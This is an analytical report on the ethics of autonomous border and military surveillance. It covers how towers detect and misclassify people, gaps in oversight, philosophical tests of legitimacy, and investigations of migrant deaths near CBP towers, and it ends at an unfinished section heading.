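# Ethical constraints on autonomous military and border surveillance with limited oversight

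## What autonomous surveillance is and what limited oversight means

Autonomous surveillance is continuous monitoring by software that detects, classifies and tracks people or objects, or flags records for attention, without a person directing each step. Armed forces use it to follow ships, vehicles and aircraft. Border agencies use it to find people who cross between official entry points and to select travellers for closer inspection. In the border systems that US agencies describe publicly, a person still decides whether to send a patrol, search a car or make an arrest.

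An ordinary camera leaves all the sorting to the person watching. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, covers old and new equipment on the US–Canada border. The oldest camera towers there, from around 2000, send pictures straight to workstations. Officials like them least, partly because somebody has to watch the pictures continuously. The autonomous towers send an alert, a message that something the system has seen or matched deserves attention, so staff can do other work until one arrives.

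### From sensor to record

Suppose a woman walks north across a desert valley at night, below a surveillance tower run by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol. CBP described how these towers work when it made them a permanent programme in 2020, and Corridor News published the text as *CBP’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Declared A Program Of Record*. A sensor, in this case radar, picks up movement (detection), and the tower turns a camera towards the spot. Algorithms analyse the image and label what they find as a person, a vehicle or something else (classification), which they learned to do from labelled examples (training data). The system then alerts a Border Patrol agent.

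The next step is human review, in which a person checks an alert before anyone acts on it. CBP says agents "have the opportunity to make the final determination" on what the object is and whether it poses a threat. This wording allows agents to review the alert but doesn't require it, and CBP's text sets no minimum for how carefully they must look. The agent then takes action, which can mean sending a patrol, calling a rescue team, keeping the camera on the person or doing nothing. The last step is the record, which consists of the images, the label, the time and the agent's decision, if someone has arranged to keep them.

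Each link depends on the one before. If the radar misses the woman, the most careful agent in the world has nothing to review.

Human review can also move to a later point in the chain. Border Patrol is studying drones that would take off by themselves when a tower or ground sensor sends an alert, according to Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*. The drones would be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three, and would find and follow people before passing live video to agents. CBP had not decided to buy any as of November 2026. But if a launch needs no one's approval, one machine's alert triggers another machine's response, and human review comes only after a drone is already overhead.

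### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alert about someone or something that is not what the system was looking for, such as a cow that the software labels a person. A missed detection is a person or event that the system should have reported and did not. Two measures go with these errors:

- The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

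In a hypothetical month, 50 people pass through the valley, and the tower sends one correct alert for each of 45 of them. It also sends 30 false alerts about cattle and deer. The detection rate is 45 of 50 people, or 90 percent. Precision is 45 of 75 alerts, or 60 percent. Engineers can usually increase one by accepting a decrease in the other. If they lower the confidence threshold for sending an alert, the tower will detect some of the five people it missed, but it will also send many more false alerts about cattle.

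A precision figure means little without a definition of what the system was supposed to find. If 15 of the 45 people were ranchers and hikers, a supplier whose software detects people would still count all 45 alerts as correct. An agency that wants to find unlawful crossers would count only 30, and precision would fall to 40 percent with no change in the equipment.

False alarms are also easier to notice than missed detections. An agent who checks a false alarm may find a cow instead of a person, but the agency learns of a missed detection only if the person turns up some other way.

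José Morales Bernal was found dead after crossing into southern New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three CBP towers. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, write that his crossing should have triggered a chain of alerts and human responses. Landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest's summary of the same investigation. The tower may have missed him, either because the radar failed to pick him up or because the software labelled him an animal. It is also possible that the tower sent a correct alert and no agent was free to answer it, which would be a failure later in the chain rather than a missed detection or a false alarm. Anduril, the company that built the towers, replied that an incident near a tower does not prove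 that the tower missed anything. That is logically correct, and it makes the record very important, because only a record could show which step failed.

### Towers, records and fused intelligence

Towers and drones sense the physical world. FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border* reports that one of the newest border towers, made by the contractor GDIT, sorts cars, people and animals by itself and can track hundreds of targets at once. People choose where a tower stands and what to do about its alerts. They can also program it to ignore certain areas, such as homes on private ranches, according to Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"*. In a recent change, GDIT's towers recognise images on the spot, so they don't need to send full-quality video to human monitors, as Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along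 the border* explains. This saves bandwidth, but if the software fails to flag someone, there may be no person watching the same scene to catch the mistake.

Other systems compare a traveller, a vehicle or a case file with stored data and produce a match or a score. The Pulitzer Center describes a case in which CBP software flagged a suspicious pattern in a car's history of border crossings in Southern California. A further check turned up 75 kilos of drugs, and officers arrested the driver. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, also had a tool called the Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond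 while their cases were pending. ICE introduced it in 2019 and retired it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

In all of these, the software does the comparing and ranking, and an officer decides on the search, the arrest or the level of supervision. An officer reviewing a score cannot see whether a man will abscond, and has only the score, the file behind it and a hunch to judge by. The officer therefore has much less evidence for spotting a software error than the tower agent, who can look at a picture and see that the "person" is a cow.

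Military fusion systems combine sources such as radar tracks, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports into one picture of who is where. Software proposes that a radar track and a radio signal belong to the same ship, gives the ship an identity and may rank it by importance. Commanders decide whether to act on the picture and with what force. Combining sources can help correct errors in any one of them, but a mistake from one source can also enter the common picture and appear to be confirmed by several. A second *Media Monitor* (2026) item relays a CNN report that an AI "hallucination" (a fluent statement with no basis in fact) produced false information that prompted US plans to intercept a Chinese vessel.

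Border surveillance is moving the same way. GDIT's towers already feed a shared picture for command centres, and CBP has told contractors it wants a single operating system for all its land, air and underground sensors, according to The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024).

### Three ways for oversight to be limited

Limited oversight of a surveillance system can mean that too few staff review its output, that no outside body can inspect the system, or that the laws meant to control such systems do not apply to it. This report uses the term for any of these problems, but it is useful to distinguish them because each has a different remedy.

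Staffing is the easiest to count. GAO found that at the end of fiscal year 2024, the Border Patrol had filled 88 of its 115 northern border posts for specialists who monitor cameras and sensors, or 77 percent. In the Swanton sector, which recorded nearly four fifths of the region's apprehensions that year, the figure was 57 percent. The agency had added 1,450 ground sensors along that border in five years, faster than it found people to monitor them. These specialists also answer radios and write intelligence reports, and only three of the region's towers were autonomous, so the staffing figures do not measure how well anyone reviews an autonomous tower's alerts.

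The northern border operation does fairly well on outside access, which is a separate matter from staffing. GAO's auditors visited six units, interviewed officials at the others and obtained the data that showed the staffing shortage. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent, accepted their recommendation to plan for filling the posts. A military operations room could have the opposite problem, with a full watch on duty day and night but no access for outside inspectors.

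Access does not guarantee good conduct either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported on another GAO assessment, which found that CBP's policies for towers, tethered balloons and ground sensors addressed none of six main privacy protections.

US federal rules require testing, monitoring and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the official definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Under an earlier version of the rules, which used the term "rights-impacting", DHS decided that a CBP system for telling people from animals and vehicles at the border did not qualify, because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to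 Grow* objects that the whole purpose of the tool is to start a series of events that ends in people's detention.

The objection is strong. The case shows how one check can weaken another, since human review became the reason for lifting the legal safeguards. That might be justified if the review were thorough, but the exemption requires only a reviewer, with no measure of what the reviewer catches.

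DHS classes Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so the rules for that category apply to it. But in January 2026, when agents were already using it in the field, ICE had not yet set up a way for people to contest its results.

### Why agencies automate, and what critics fear

Operators argue first that agents have too much ground to cover. The northern border runs for nearly 4,000 miles, each Border Patrol station there covers an average of about 82 miles, and the number of agents fell from 2,073 to 1,948 between 2019 and 2024. People are also bad at watching empty land. In 2006 the governor of Texas put border cameras on the web for the public to watch, but the audience steadily shrank, according to Washington Technology. CBP told contractors in 2024 that its own agents miss too many crossings because they spend long shifts in front of screens. More conventional cameras would need more people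 to watch them, while autonomous towers free agents to respond sooner and with a better idea of what they will meet. CBP calls the technology a "force multiplier". Faster detection can also save lives. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh of the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, told The Markup that remote towers and similar tools have helped the Border Patrol rescue migrants who were hurt, ill or dehydrated. These arguments are reasonable, but the agency's stated aim is that operators "would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance", which would make thin staffing part of the system's design.

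Critics worry first about who ends up on camera. EFF (2026) describes a network pointed at towns, school playgrounds and backyards, where most of the people in view are at home. The option to mask out private houses partly addresses this, but outsiders can't easily learn how often it is used. Eliza Aspen of Amnesty International told The Markup that these technologies are prone to bias and error and may lead to discrimination against racial minorities and people in poverty. Secrecy makes these problems worse because, as Mizue Aizeki of the Surveillance Resistance Lab pointed out, people can hardly challenge in court a system whose workings they cannot see. Some critics think the towers put lives at risk even when they work. The border researcher Samuel Chambers says that surveillance makes crossings take more time, energy and water, and so adds to deaths from heat and dehydration. Putzel-Kavanaugh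 is less sure about the effect of full automation, which might push people onto more dangerous routes or lead them to walk up to a tower and ask for help.

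## What would make such monitoring legitimate

Operators and critics disagree partly about facts, such as how often a surveillance tower misses people, and partly about what would justify the surveillance even if they agreed on the facts. The second disagreement is about legitimacy, which is easily confused with legality and public acceptance. A system is legal if the law permits it. Public acceptance depends on what people think of the system, which a poll can measure. A system is legitimate if it is a justified use of power, and establishing that requires an argument.

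DHS's decision that CBP's tool for telling people from animals was not "rights-impacting" settled which federal rules applied, but left open whether CBP was right to use the tool. Public acceptance can also be a misleading sign of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses an imaginary court system that really aims at peace and stability but lets people believe it aims at justice, because they then accept its rulings more readily. Such courts might be very popular, but only because the public misunderstood their purpose.

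### Tests for just surveillance

Just war theory is a body of thought, some 2,000 years old, about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance*, adapts it to surveillance. The starting point is that watching people without their consent always does them some harm, so the watcher needs reasons strong enough to outweigh it. These tests matter most for towers, drones and data-matching:

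- Cause: the watcher needs a serious reason, such as protecting lives. Hunting for political dissidents doesn't qualify.
- Authority: the watcher needs the moral standing to watch. A legitimate state has a strong claim, because it has a duty to protect its citizens, but the claim is doubtful if no rules govern how it handles the information.
- Necessity: the watcher should try less harmful methods first, unless trying them would alert the target and ruin the surveillance.
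- Chance of success: cameras that are supposed to deter crime and don't deter it lose their justification. Macnish cites figures suggesting that this happened with street cameras in Britain.
- Proportionality: the harm must be in proportion to the cause, both for the programme as a whole and for each method. Cameras in streets where thieves often steal cars are easier to defend than taps on every telephone in the city.
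- Discrimination: the watcher should aim at legitimate targets and limit the watching of everyone else.

Macnish adds that the real motive must match the stated one, and that the watcher should declare the surveillance. This is awkward for covert work, but a state can at least announce that an agency exists and watches people, even if it doesn't announce each operation.

A system that fails one test can't make up for it by doing well on another. Hewlett-Packard, for example, monitored employees' phone conversations to find a leak. Macnish accepts that the company had some cause, but argues that monitoring the whole workforce, including calls to doctors and spouses, might still have been disproportionate. Authority is the only test that might be dispensable, and a system that passes every test is justified.

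Discrimination between legitimate and illegitimate targets is the hardest test for a border tower to meet. Soldiers wear uniforms, but a watcher often doesn't know who is guilty and may be watching to find out. Macnish proposes judging the decision to watch by the evidence available beforehand. On this view, police do an innocent man no injustice by watching him if they had strong evidence against him, but watching a man without evidence is wrong even if he turns out to be guilty.

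Before the radar picks up the woman in the desert valley, nobody has any evidence about her, so a strict reading of the test would rule out every scan. Knowing that smugglers use the valley gives no reason to suspect any particular rancher who lives there. It is more convincing to treat the brief scan as a minor intrusion and apply the test to what comes after it, when the camera zooms in, follows her and stores the images. The alert then becomes the prior evidence, so the moral justification for tracking her depends partly on its precision. In the earlier hypothetical month, an agent who acted on every alert would have tracked ranchers, hikers and cattle more often than unlawful crossers.

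Macnish's theory also does not cover children. In a reply to critics, Macnish limits it to adults who have not consented, but EFF found playgrounds within view of border towers.

*An Ethics For The New Surveillance* (1998), by the sociologist Gary Marx, takes a looser approach, listing 29 questions about the means of surveillance, the conditions of data collection and the uses of the data. More good answers make a practice more ethical, but no single bad answer rules it out. Macnish complains that the list is unwieldy, lacks an argument for its principles and omits discrimination. Marx had already conceded some of this to a reviewer, and replied that in such varied territory "an imperfect compass" is more useful than a detailed map.

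The list is most useful for what happens after an alert, where Macnish offers less guidance. Marx asks whether a person reviews the machine's results, whether the people affected can see the findings and how the system produced them, whether they can challenge them, and whether redress follows a mistake. He also asks whether data stays with its original collector. (Helen Nissenbaum's later theory of contextual integrity, on which information should keep to the norms of the setting it came from, develops a similar concern.)

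Marx defines validity as whether a technique measures what it is supposed to measure. He writes that nobody opposes validity in public, but watchers are sometimes privately indifferent to it because they value the technology as a scare tactic or assume that the people they test are guilty anyway. An agency that wanted towers mainly as a deterrent would have similarly little incentive to correct the towers' errors. Marx also distinguishes direct measurements from remote inferences. A drug test may detect drug use correctly and still be a poor guide to how well someone works. ICE's retired score for the risk of absconding was also a remote inference.

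Consent won't do much to justify border surveillance. Marx describes a Canadian airline's notice that told passengers they didn't have to submit to a search if they chose not to board. He "agreed" to be searched because the alternative was days in a car or on a train, and he calls the notice disingenuous. A family living within range of a surveillance tower has even less choice.

### Publicity, and policies that fail if disclosed

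Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political principles in 1795. Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's translation, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action, and it fails the test if officials would defeat it by announcing it. A principle that passes may still be unjust, because a despot strong enough to ignore opposition could announce nearly anything.

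Taken too literally, the publicity test would rule out ordinary policing. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid would fail, but this hardly makes it unjust. The more general rule "police may carry out raids on dates they don't disclose" passes easily. However, so would "the agency may do whatever protects the border", which could be used to justify almost anything. The legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 work the Stanford Encyclopedia draws on, suggests asking why publicity would defeat a policy. Failure under publicity is a sign of injustice only if the reason for the failure is morally sound. Smugglers would use a published map of a tower's blind spots to avoid it, but that is no reason to object to the tower. If a programme would collapse once disclosed because residents had good reasons to object to recordings of their backyards, its need for secrecy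 counts against it.

The American political philosopher John Rawls held that officials should justify political power with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes Rawls's further requirement that the evidence be "open to public view". An agency can meet the first requirement by saying that surveillance towers save lives, but it fails the second if the figures on lives saved are secret.

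Some policies would fail if officials disclosed them in full. The political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that officials can't ask the public to approve a secret without revealing it. His answer, developed with Amy Gutmann, is to debate the secrecy in public while keeping the details secret. Citizens should know the policy and that officials are withholding details, have a chance to decide in advance whether this is justified, and be able to review the details afterwards.

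In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes secrets by whether people know they exist. When people know that an agency is withholding something, the secret is shallow, and they can ask for the information, sue or vote. A secret is deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The undisclosed error rates of a visible tower in the desert are a fairly shallow secret, while a risk score that travellers have never heard of is a deep one.

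Sagar objects to Thompson's answer because the executive decides how much harm disclosure would do, so the evidence comes from the party under suspicion. Even giving reasons for secrecy can reveal something, and an agency can always claim that it would. US intelligence agencies refused for decades to publish even their total budget, and William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence, told Congress that a single figure would soon lead to a description of the details. The government has nevertheless published a total since 2007. Thompson's answer therefore needs someone outside the agency to test the agency's claims about harm. The public debate is still useful, because without it nobody would know which claims to test.

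### Unchecked power and fair procedure

Republican political theory (an old tradition, unrelated to the US party) is about who is in control, whereas publicity is about what people know. Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary philosopher, defined domination in 1997 as having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains that power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without answering for it or considering the interests of those subject to it. Prospect's *Just freedom* retells Pettit's example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora isn't free because her husband could interfere with her choices, even though he doesn't and denies her nothing.

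On this view, an agency that can follow anyone in a border town and answers to nobody makes the residents less free even if it never misuses an image. Pettit's theory leaves room for power that the people subject to it control, so the remedy is to give them that control through law, inspection and the ability to change the policy. *Nothing to hide nothing to fear retorts* (Sharp, 2014) quotes at length an interview in which the historian Quentin Skinner goes further and argues that freedom is secure "only where there is no surveillance". That standard is too strict, since it would rule out a well-regulated camera at an airport gate.

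Supporters of surveillance can use the theory too. Smugglers who hold migrants for ransom dominate them, and a state that stops the smugglers removes that domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes between the state's duty to protect citizens from one another and what it owes them in its own dealings with them. A border agency might protect people from one another very well and still be an unchecked power itself.

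The psychologist Tom Tyler approached authority by asking people about it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts. Their view of whether the authorities had behaved fairly did more to shape their support for them than whether the result had gone their way. Tyler calls this support legitimacy, but in the terms used here it is closer to acceptance. (Whether disclosure also raises trust is something researchers have tested in separate experiments.)

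At a border, a courteous officer who listens to a driver can make a search more acceptable even if the alert behind it was wrong and the driver has no way of finding out. Fair procedure adds to legitimacy when it can change the result. Marx counts seeing the evidence and being able to challenge it among the basics of procedural justice. Mobile Fortify did not meet that standard, because agents used it before ICE had set up a way to contest its matches.

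### Can good results justify a system nobody can inspect?

A secret surveillance system might find lost migrants and intercept weapons, but stop working if smugglers learned how it operates. The people it rescues would be unlikely to want it shut down for lack of an auditor. In the most radical form of this argument, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that secrecy can make an act right if the act does good only while it stays secret, and that it may be best to keep this doctrine secret too.

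Pozen replies that this assumes officials make better decisions without outside scrutiny and also choose the right goals. Small groups that hear no objections tend to do worse, and being expert at finding smugglers doesn't make officials expert at weighing a rescue against the privacy of a whole town. It is also hard to know whether the results are good. Sagar recalls US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defending warrantless surveillance as "extremely helpful" against terrorism, while saying that secrecy prevented him from giving public examples. A border agency could also be honestly mistaken about its results, because it seldom learns what it failed to detect.

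Good results are necessary, since a system with no chance of success fails Macnish's test, but they can't be sufficient. Officials who track a person without grounds wrong that person whatever they find, and officials with unchecked power still lack oversight when they use it to do good. A defender might let an inspector with a security clearance confirm the results in private. This is sensible, but it gives up the original claim that good results can justify a system nobody can inspect.

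### Do states owe non-citizens the same justification?

The best argument for owing non-citizens less justification is that citizens live under a state's laws all their lives, pay for its agencies and can vote its leaders out, so they have a special claim to its reasons. Rawls addressed public reason to citizens. Marx limits his questions to ordinary domestic settings and people with full citizenship, and expects the answers to differ elsewhere. The philosopher David Miller adds that keeping someone out of a state is less serious than coercion, because it prevents one course of action and leaves others open.

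Arash Abizadeh, the political theorist to whom Miller was replying, argues that a border regime coerces outsiders as well as members and therefore owes both a justification. Border surveillance fits this description, since an alert can lead to a chase, handcuffs and detention. In *Perpetual Peace*, the essay that sets out the publicity test, Kant also refers to the rights of other people in general. The right to government information may or may not extend to outsiders, depending on its basis. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* distinguishes an argument for this right based on human rights from one based on democratic citizenship, and only the human-rights argument would clearly cover a migrant who has never lived in the country.

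The towers can't tell citizens from foreigners, which weakens the argument for a lower standard for foreigners. The woman in the valley may be a migrant or a rancher's daughter, and the system has watched her before anyone knows which. A state that owes citizens accurate alerts and limits on data storage must therefore provide them for everyone in view. Citizenship can still matter later, most obviously for who may vote on the policy and who may stay, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether someone can correct a false match or get help in the desert.

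### Do armed forces fall under the same norms?

Armed forces have a much stronger case for secrecy. An enemy who learns what a sensor can detect will hide from it, and soldiers may die as a result. Enemy soldiers also have a weaker claim against being watched. Macnish draws on Michael Walzer's argument that people who take up arms in uniform give up their immunity from attack, which suggests that they also give up any immunity from surveillance. Commanders also cannot hold a public debate before each operation.

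But these points concern enemies in wartime, and armed forces also watch many other people. A system that follows merchant ships in peacetime watches civilians, as does a military drone on loan to a border agency. Marx warns of "normalizing states of exception", in which rules meant for an emergency become routine. The tests themselves also come from the ethics of war, and discrimination is one of the oldest. An army that relies on software to decide which boat is hostile has, if anything, a stronger duty to know how often the software is wrong, because the army may fire a missile in response.

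Military planners can answer that peacetime secrecy protects wartime advantage, and that an enemy can exploit a sensor's weaknesses for years. This justifies publishing later and telling fewer people in the meantime, but it doesn't justify telling no one. Pozen points out that a secret gains some democratic standing when officials share it with lawyers in another department, and more when legislators or judges know it. The same norms can therefore apply to an army and a border agency, although different people would check the army's monitoring and the public account of it would come later.

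### What the standards require of data, records and disclosure

| Standard | Data quality | Audit trail | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just surveillance (Macnish) | Known precision and detection rates, because an alert serves as evidence and a system needs a chance of success | What operators knew before they followed someone, because later results can't justify the decision | The existence and purpose of the surveillance, without each operation |
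| Questions for new surveillance (Marx) | Valid results, with checks for errors that keep falling on the same group | Who had access to the data and where it went | The findings and how the system reached them, for the person affected |
| Publicity (Kant, Rawls, Luban, Thompson) | Performance figures that outsiders can check, because officials must defend the policy with evidence | Records that last until citizens can review the details | The policy and the fact of secrecy at once, and the details later |
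| Non-domination (Pettit) | Limits on what the system collects, because even accurate data gives its holder power | Records that the operator can't alter and an outside body can act on | Enough for the people watched to contest and change the policy |
| Fair procedure (Tyler) | The same standard of accuracy for everyone, because people expect neutral treatment | The reason for each stop, in a form that the person can answer | Notice and an explanation for the person stopped |

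A system can meet some of these demands and fail others. A tower that never made a mistake would meet every demand in the data-quality column except the republican limit on collection, but it would still fail on publicity and non-domination if its operator sealed the records. An agency could also be fully open about a system that has no justification, for example by publishing everything about a tower that labels every cow a person.

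A fuller audit trail makes the agency easier to check but also gives it more power over the people in the footage. To show why the tower followed the woman in the valley, the agency has to keep her image. To let anyone look for missed detections, it must also keep footage in which the software reported nobody, and much of that footage will show people at home. The agency could reduce this conflict by keeping the system's labels and the agents' decisions for years, deleting most images much sooner, and giving an outside body control over the sample that remains.

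## How border towers detect people and why they miss them

The claim that border towers save lives depends on how often they detect the people in front of them, as does whether they meet Macnish's test that surveillance should have a reasonable chance of success. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) records that CBP's existing towers have met the programme's formal detection requirement, but it gives no detection rate. The most extensive public evidence on missed detections comes from journalists, who counted the people who died near towers. Their count is alarming, but interpreting it requires knowing how a tower works, because the system can lose a person at several points between the radar and the patrol.

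### From radar to dispatch

Anduril's border towers are about 30 feet high and carry a radar and powerful cameras. The system detects moving objects within a radius of several miles, according to Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021). Using the radar to aim the camera makes sense because a radar can search a valley much faster than a zoomed-in camera can. But the radar may never direct the camera to a woman who has collapsed under a bush and stopped moving. The people who most need help may therefore be the hardest to find, unless the tower was already tracking them when they collapsed.

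Next, Anduril's software, Lattice, classifies moving objects by type. Published examples range from humans and birds to incoming cruise missiles. The tower then tracks the object. Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border* gives the cameras' range for detecting a human as 2.8 kilometres. A person who crosses the full 5.6-kilometre diameter of that area at four kilometres an hour is within range for almost an hour and a half. The tower can observe such a person many times, so one blurred image should not matter. A missed detection is more likely to come from a problem that lasts for the whole walk, such as a ridge blocking the view, a dead camera or software that mislabels the person every time.

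The alert then appears on an agent's screen. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) quotes a CBP privacy document in which the screen displays the event "for further investigation or dismissal based on activity occurring". Dismissal is therefore a normal outcome, and an agent can dismiss a correct alert. If the agent sends a patrol instead, the result depends on who is free and how far away they are.

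Some older towers are much taller and have a longer range. The Star's *Surveillance tech makes US-Mexico border even deadlier* (2022) describes one in the Arizona desert that rises more than 150 feet and has a viewing range of up to 7.5 miles. CBP is now adding autonomous functions to these older towers. But viewing range can overstate how far away a tower can detect people, because a camera may show a hillside clearly at a distance where nobody could pick out a person on it.

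### How many towers, and at what cost

GAO's assessment gives the number of towers now standing as 803 in most places and 830 in one. The lower figure is probably right, because GAO also reports that CBP will add 1,497 new towers to reach 2,300, which implies 803 existing towers. The 830 figure looks like a typo with two digits swapped. *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026) repeats it, while MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego use 803.

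CBP expects to finish in March 2034. The plan has grown more than sixfold from its earlier notional target of 350 towers. Officials told GAO that the 1,497 new towers will be long-range autonomous models for coasts and waters, so most of the growth will be outside the deserts where the known deaths occurred. CBP plans to deliver 175 towers in the nearer term, matching the number DHS approved for purchase between 2022 and 2024.

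Anduril has supplied autonomous towers under a 2020 contract. Three other suppliers won contracts in 2023 and will compete for future orders. GDIT has a share of a 14-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, according to an ArcaMax news story. Israeli-owned Elbit also builds border towers. Federal law now requires AI on all new border towers, according to *Media Monitor*.

The $1 billion often quoted as the programme's cost is roughly the funding it expects from a single budget law passed in 2025, and that money has to cover upgrades to old towers as well as new ones. In 2024 DHS approved $34 million for up to 42 autonomous towers, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $1.2 billion before repairs, and long-range models may well cost more. There is no firmer total because the programme has run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets its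 cost, schedule and performance goals. CBP officials blamed this on changes in funding and orders to buy particular towers. To simplify approval, they proposed leaving out the analysis of whether the programme is affordable. They also told GAO that they need more money than planned to maintain the towers already scheduled.

Tests of the future towers have not begun. This matters more because the government cancelled an earlier attempt, a $1 billion "virtual fence", in 2011 over problems with the technology and its deployment, according to Axios.

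### The count of deaths near towers

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published *Dying on Camera*, a 15-month investigation. The main article, by O'Donnell and Guo, reports that more than 1,050 people died within range of border towers between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died within range of autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021. The journalists write that the deaths "are not failures of a few towers" (quoted in Matias, 2026), because they found deaths within the advertised range of nearly two thirds of the towers they analysed.

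*Media Monitor* summarises how the journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. For Arizona, the journalists used more than 1,700 cases from the aid group Humane Borders. Another group, No More Deaths, supplied nearly 1,000 from California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas. Most of Texas had no shared database, so the journalists asked the sheriffs of 17 counties for records. Fourteen sent usable records, totalling more than 4,000 pages, and some counties charged between $300 and $1,300. The journalists left out deaths whose location was too vague.

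The journalists took the towers' positions from EFF's map and checked them against satellite images. Older images showed roughly when each tower was built, which mattered because a tower could not have detected someone who died before then. Greg Hess, the medical examiner for Pima County in Arizona, advised on how to estimate a time of death from the condition of a body. The journalists also used terrain maps to estimate whether a hill would have blocked the tower's view of the place where the person died.

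The total of nearly 4,000 cases over about eleven years, or roughly 360 a year, is probably too low. EFF has mapped about 600 of roughly 800 towers, partly because CBP publishes no full map, and many bodies are missing from the records. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* reports that Border Patrol counted 557 deaths in fiscal year 2021 and describes the official tolls as likely severe undercounts.

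José Morales Bernal, the best-known case, died 360 feet from a tower, so distance hardly explains the failure. He was within range of three towers. If each had a 90 percent chance of detecting him, and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss him only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three misses for three separate reasons are therefore unlikely. A better guess is that the towers shared a fault, which could easily happen if they used the same software, or that nobody acted on an alert.

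The other detailed case comes from the Otay Mountain Wilderness near San Diego, one of the most heavily watched strips of land in the world. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes the case of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed on September 14, 2025. As she walked, she sent voice messages to her mother and sister. In the last one, sent that afternoon, she said she could not go on. Her remains were recovered about two weeks later. According to *Media Monitor*, a General Dynamics tower a mile away had the spot in view, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill. Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases in four years in which remains were found within range of a tower in this area. Using terrain analysis, MIT Technology Review estimated that a camera would have had a clear view in more than half of them.

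### Broken towers, hills, cattle and unanswered alerts

The investigation points to several causes, and they have little in common except the result.

Broken equipment is the simplest reason towers miss people. In October 2024 NBC News obtained an internal memo showing that 30 percent of the older-style camera towers did not work. Border Patrol didn't answer the journalists' question about whether the tower in view of Gómez Hernández was working. Part of the trouble was that no single agency was in charge. Border Patrol relies on the cameras, but the Federal Aviation Administration handled the repair contracts, as Reason explains. GDIT said that its contract did not cover monitoring or maintenance. CBP officials told GAO that the older towers have been working more of the time since February 2025, thanks to spare parts and new radars, cameras and power supplies. The existing towers have officially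 met the availability requirement, one of the programme's three formal requirements, but this evidently did not guarantee that a given camera would be working at a given time.

Terrain explains some of the deaths, but apparently not most. On Otay Mountain, up to half the remains lay where a hill may have blocked the view, and Anduril did not answer questions about how its towers perform in mountains. Across the whole border, the journalists found that most deaths did not occur in blind spots. However, they assessed the view only of the place where someone died, not of the route there. A person who died in a gully may have crossed a mile of open ground to reach it, and someone who died in the open may have spent most of the journey behind a ridge.

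Misclassification is harder to see from outside. Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials told the journalists that algorithms had labelled groups of people as cattle. They also described crossings that the towers failed to capture. Labelling people as cattle is a much worse error than labelling a cow as a person, which wastes a few seconds of an agent's time. A tower that alerted agents to every herd would be useless on ranchland, and the natural way to avoid this is to send no alert for animals. Agents would then never see the image of a mislabelled group, so they couldn't correct the error. These accounts are good evidence that the error happens, but they don't show how often.

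The last cause is how agents respond to alerts, not the software. Agents said they were stretched too thin to answer every alert. This is partly a matter of staffing, but they also have a lot to monitor. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* describes an operations room in Tucson with live feeds from hundreds of motion sensors, cameras hidden in trees and high-powered camera towers. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths is more critical, saying that people in need of rescue "are not a priority".

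The drones that Border Patrol was studying in November 2026, which would take off within five minutes of an alert, could help with some of these problems. A drone can look behind a hill and keep a group in view after a tower loses track of it, while agents drive towards it. It could also save agents a wasted journey by showing that an alert was false. But a drone that waits for an alert wouldn't launch if the radar found nothing or the software mistook people for a herd of cattle. Drones also don't add agents, so if there are too few patrols, they may only provide clearer video of someone nobody reaches in time.

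### Do the deaths prove that the towers missed people?

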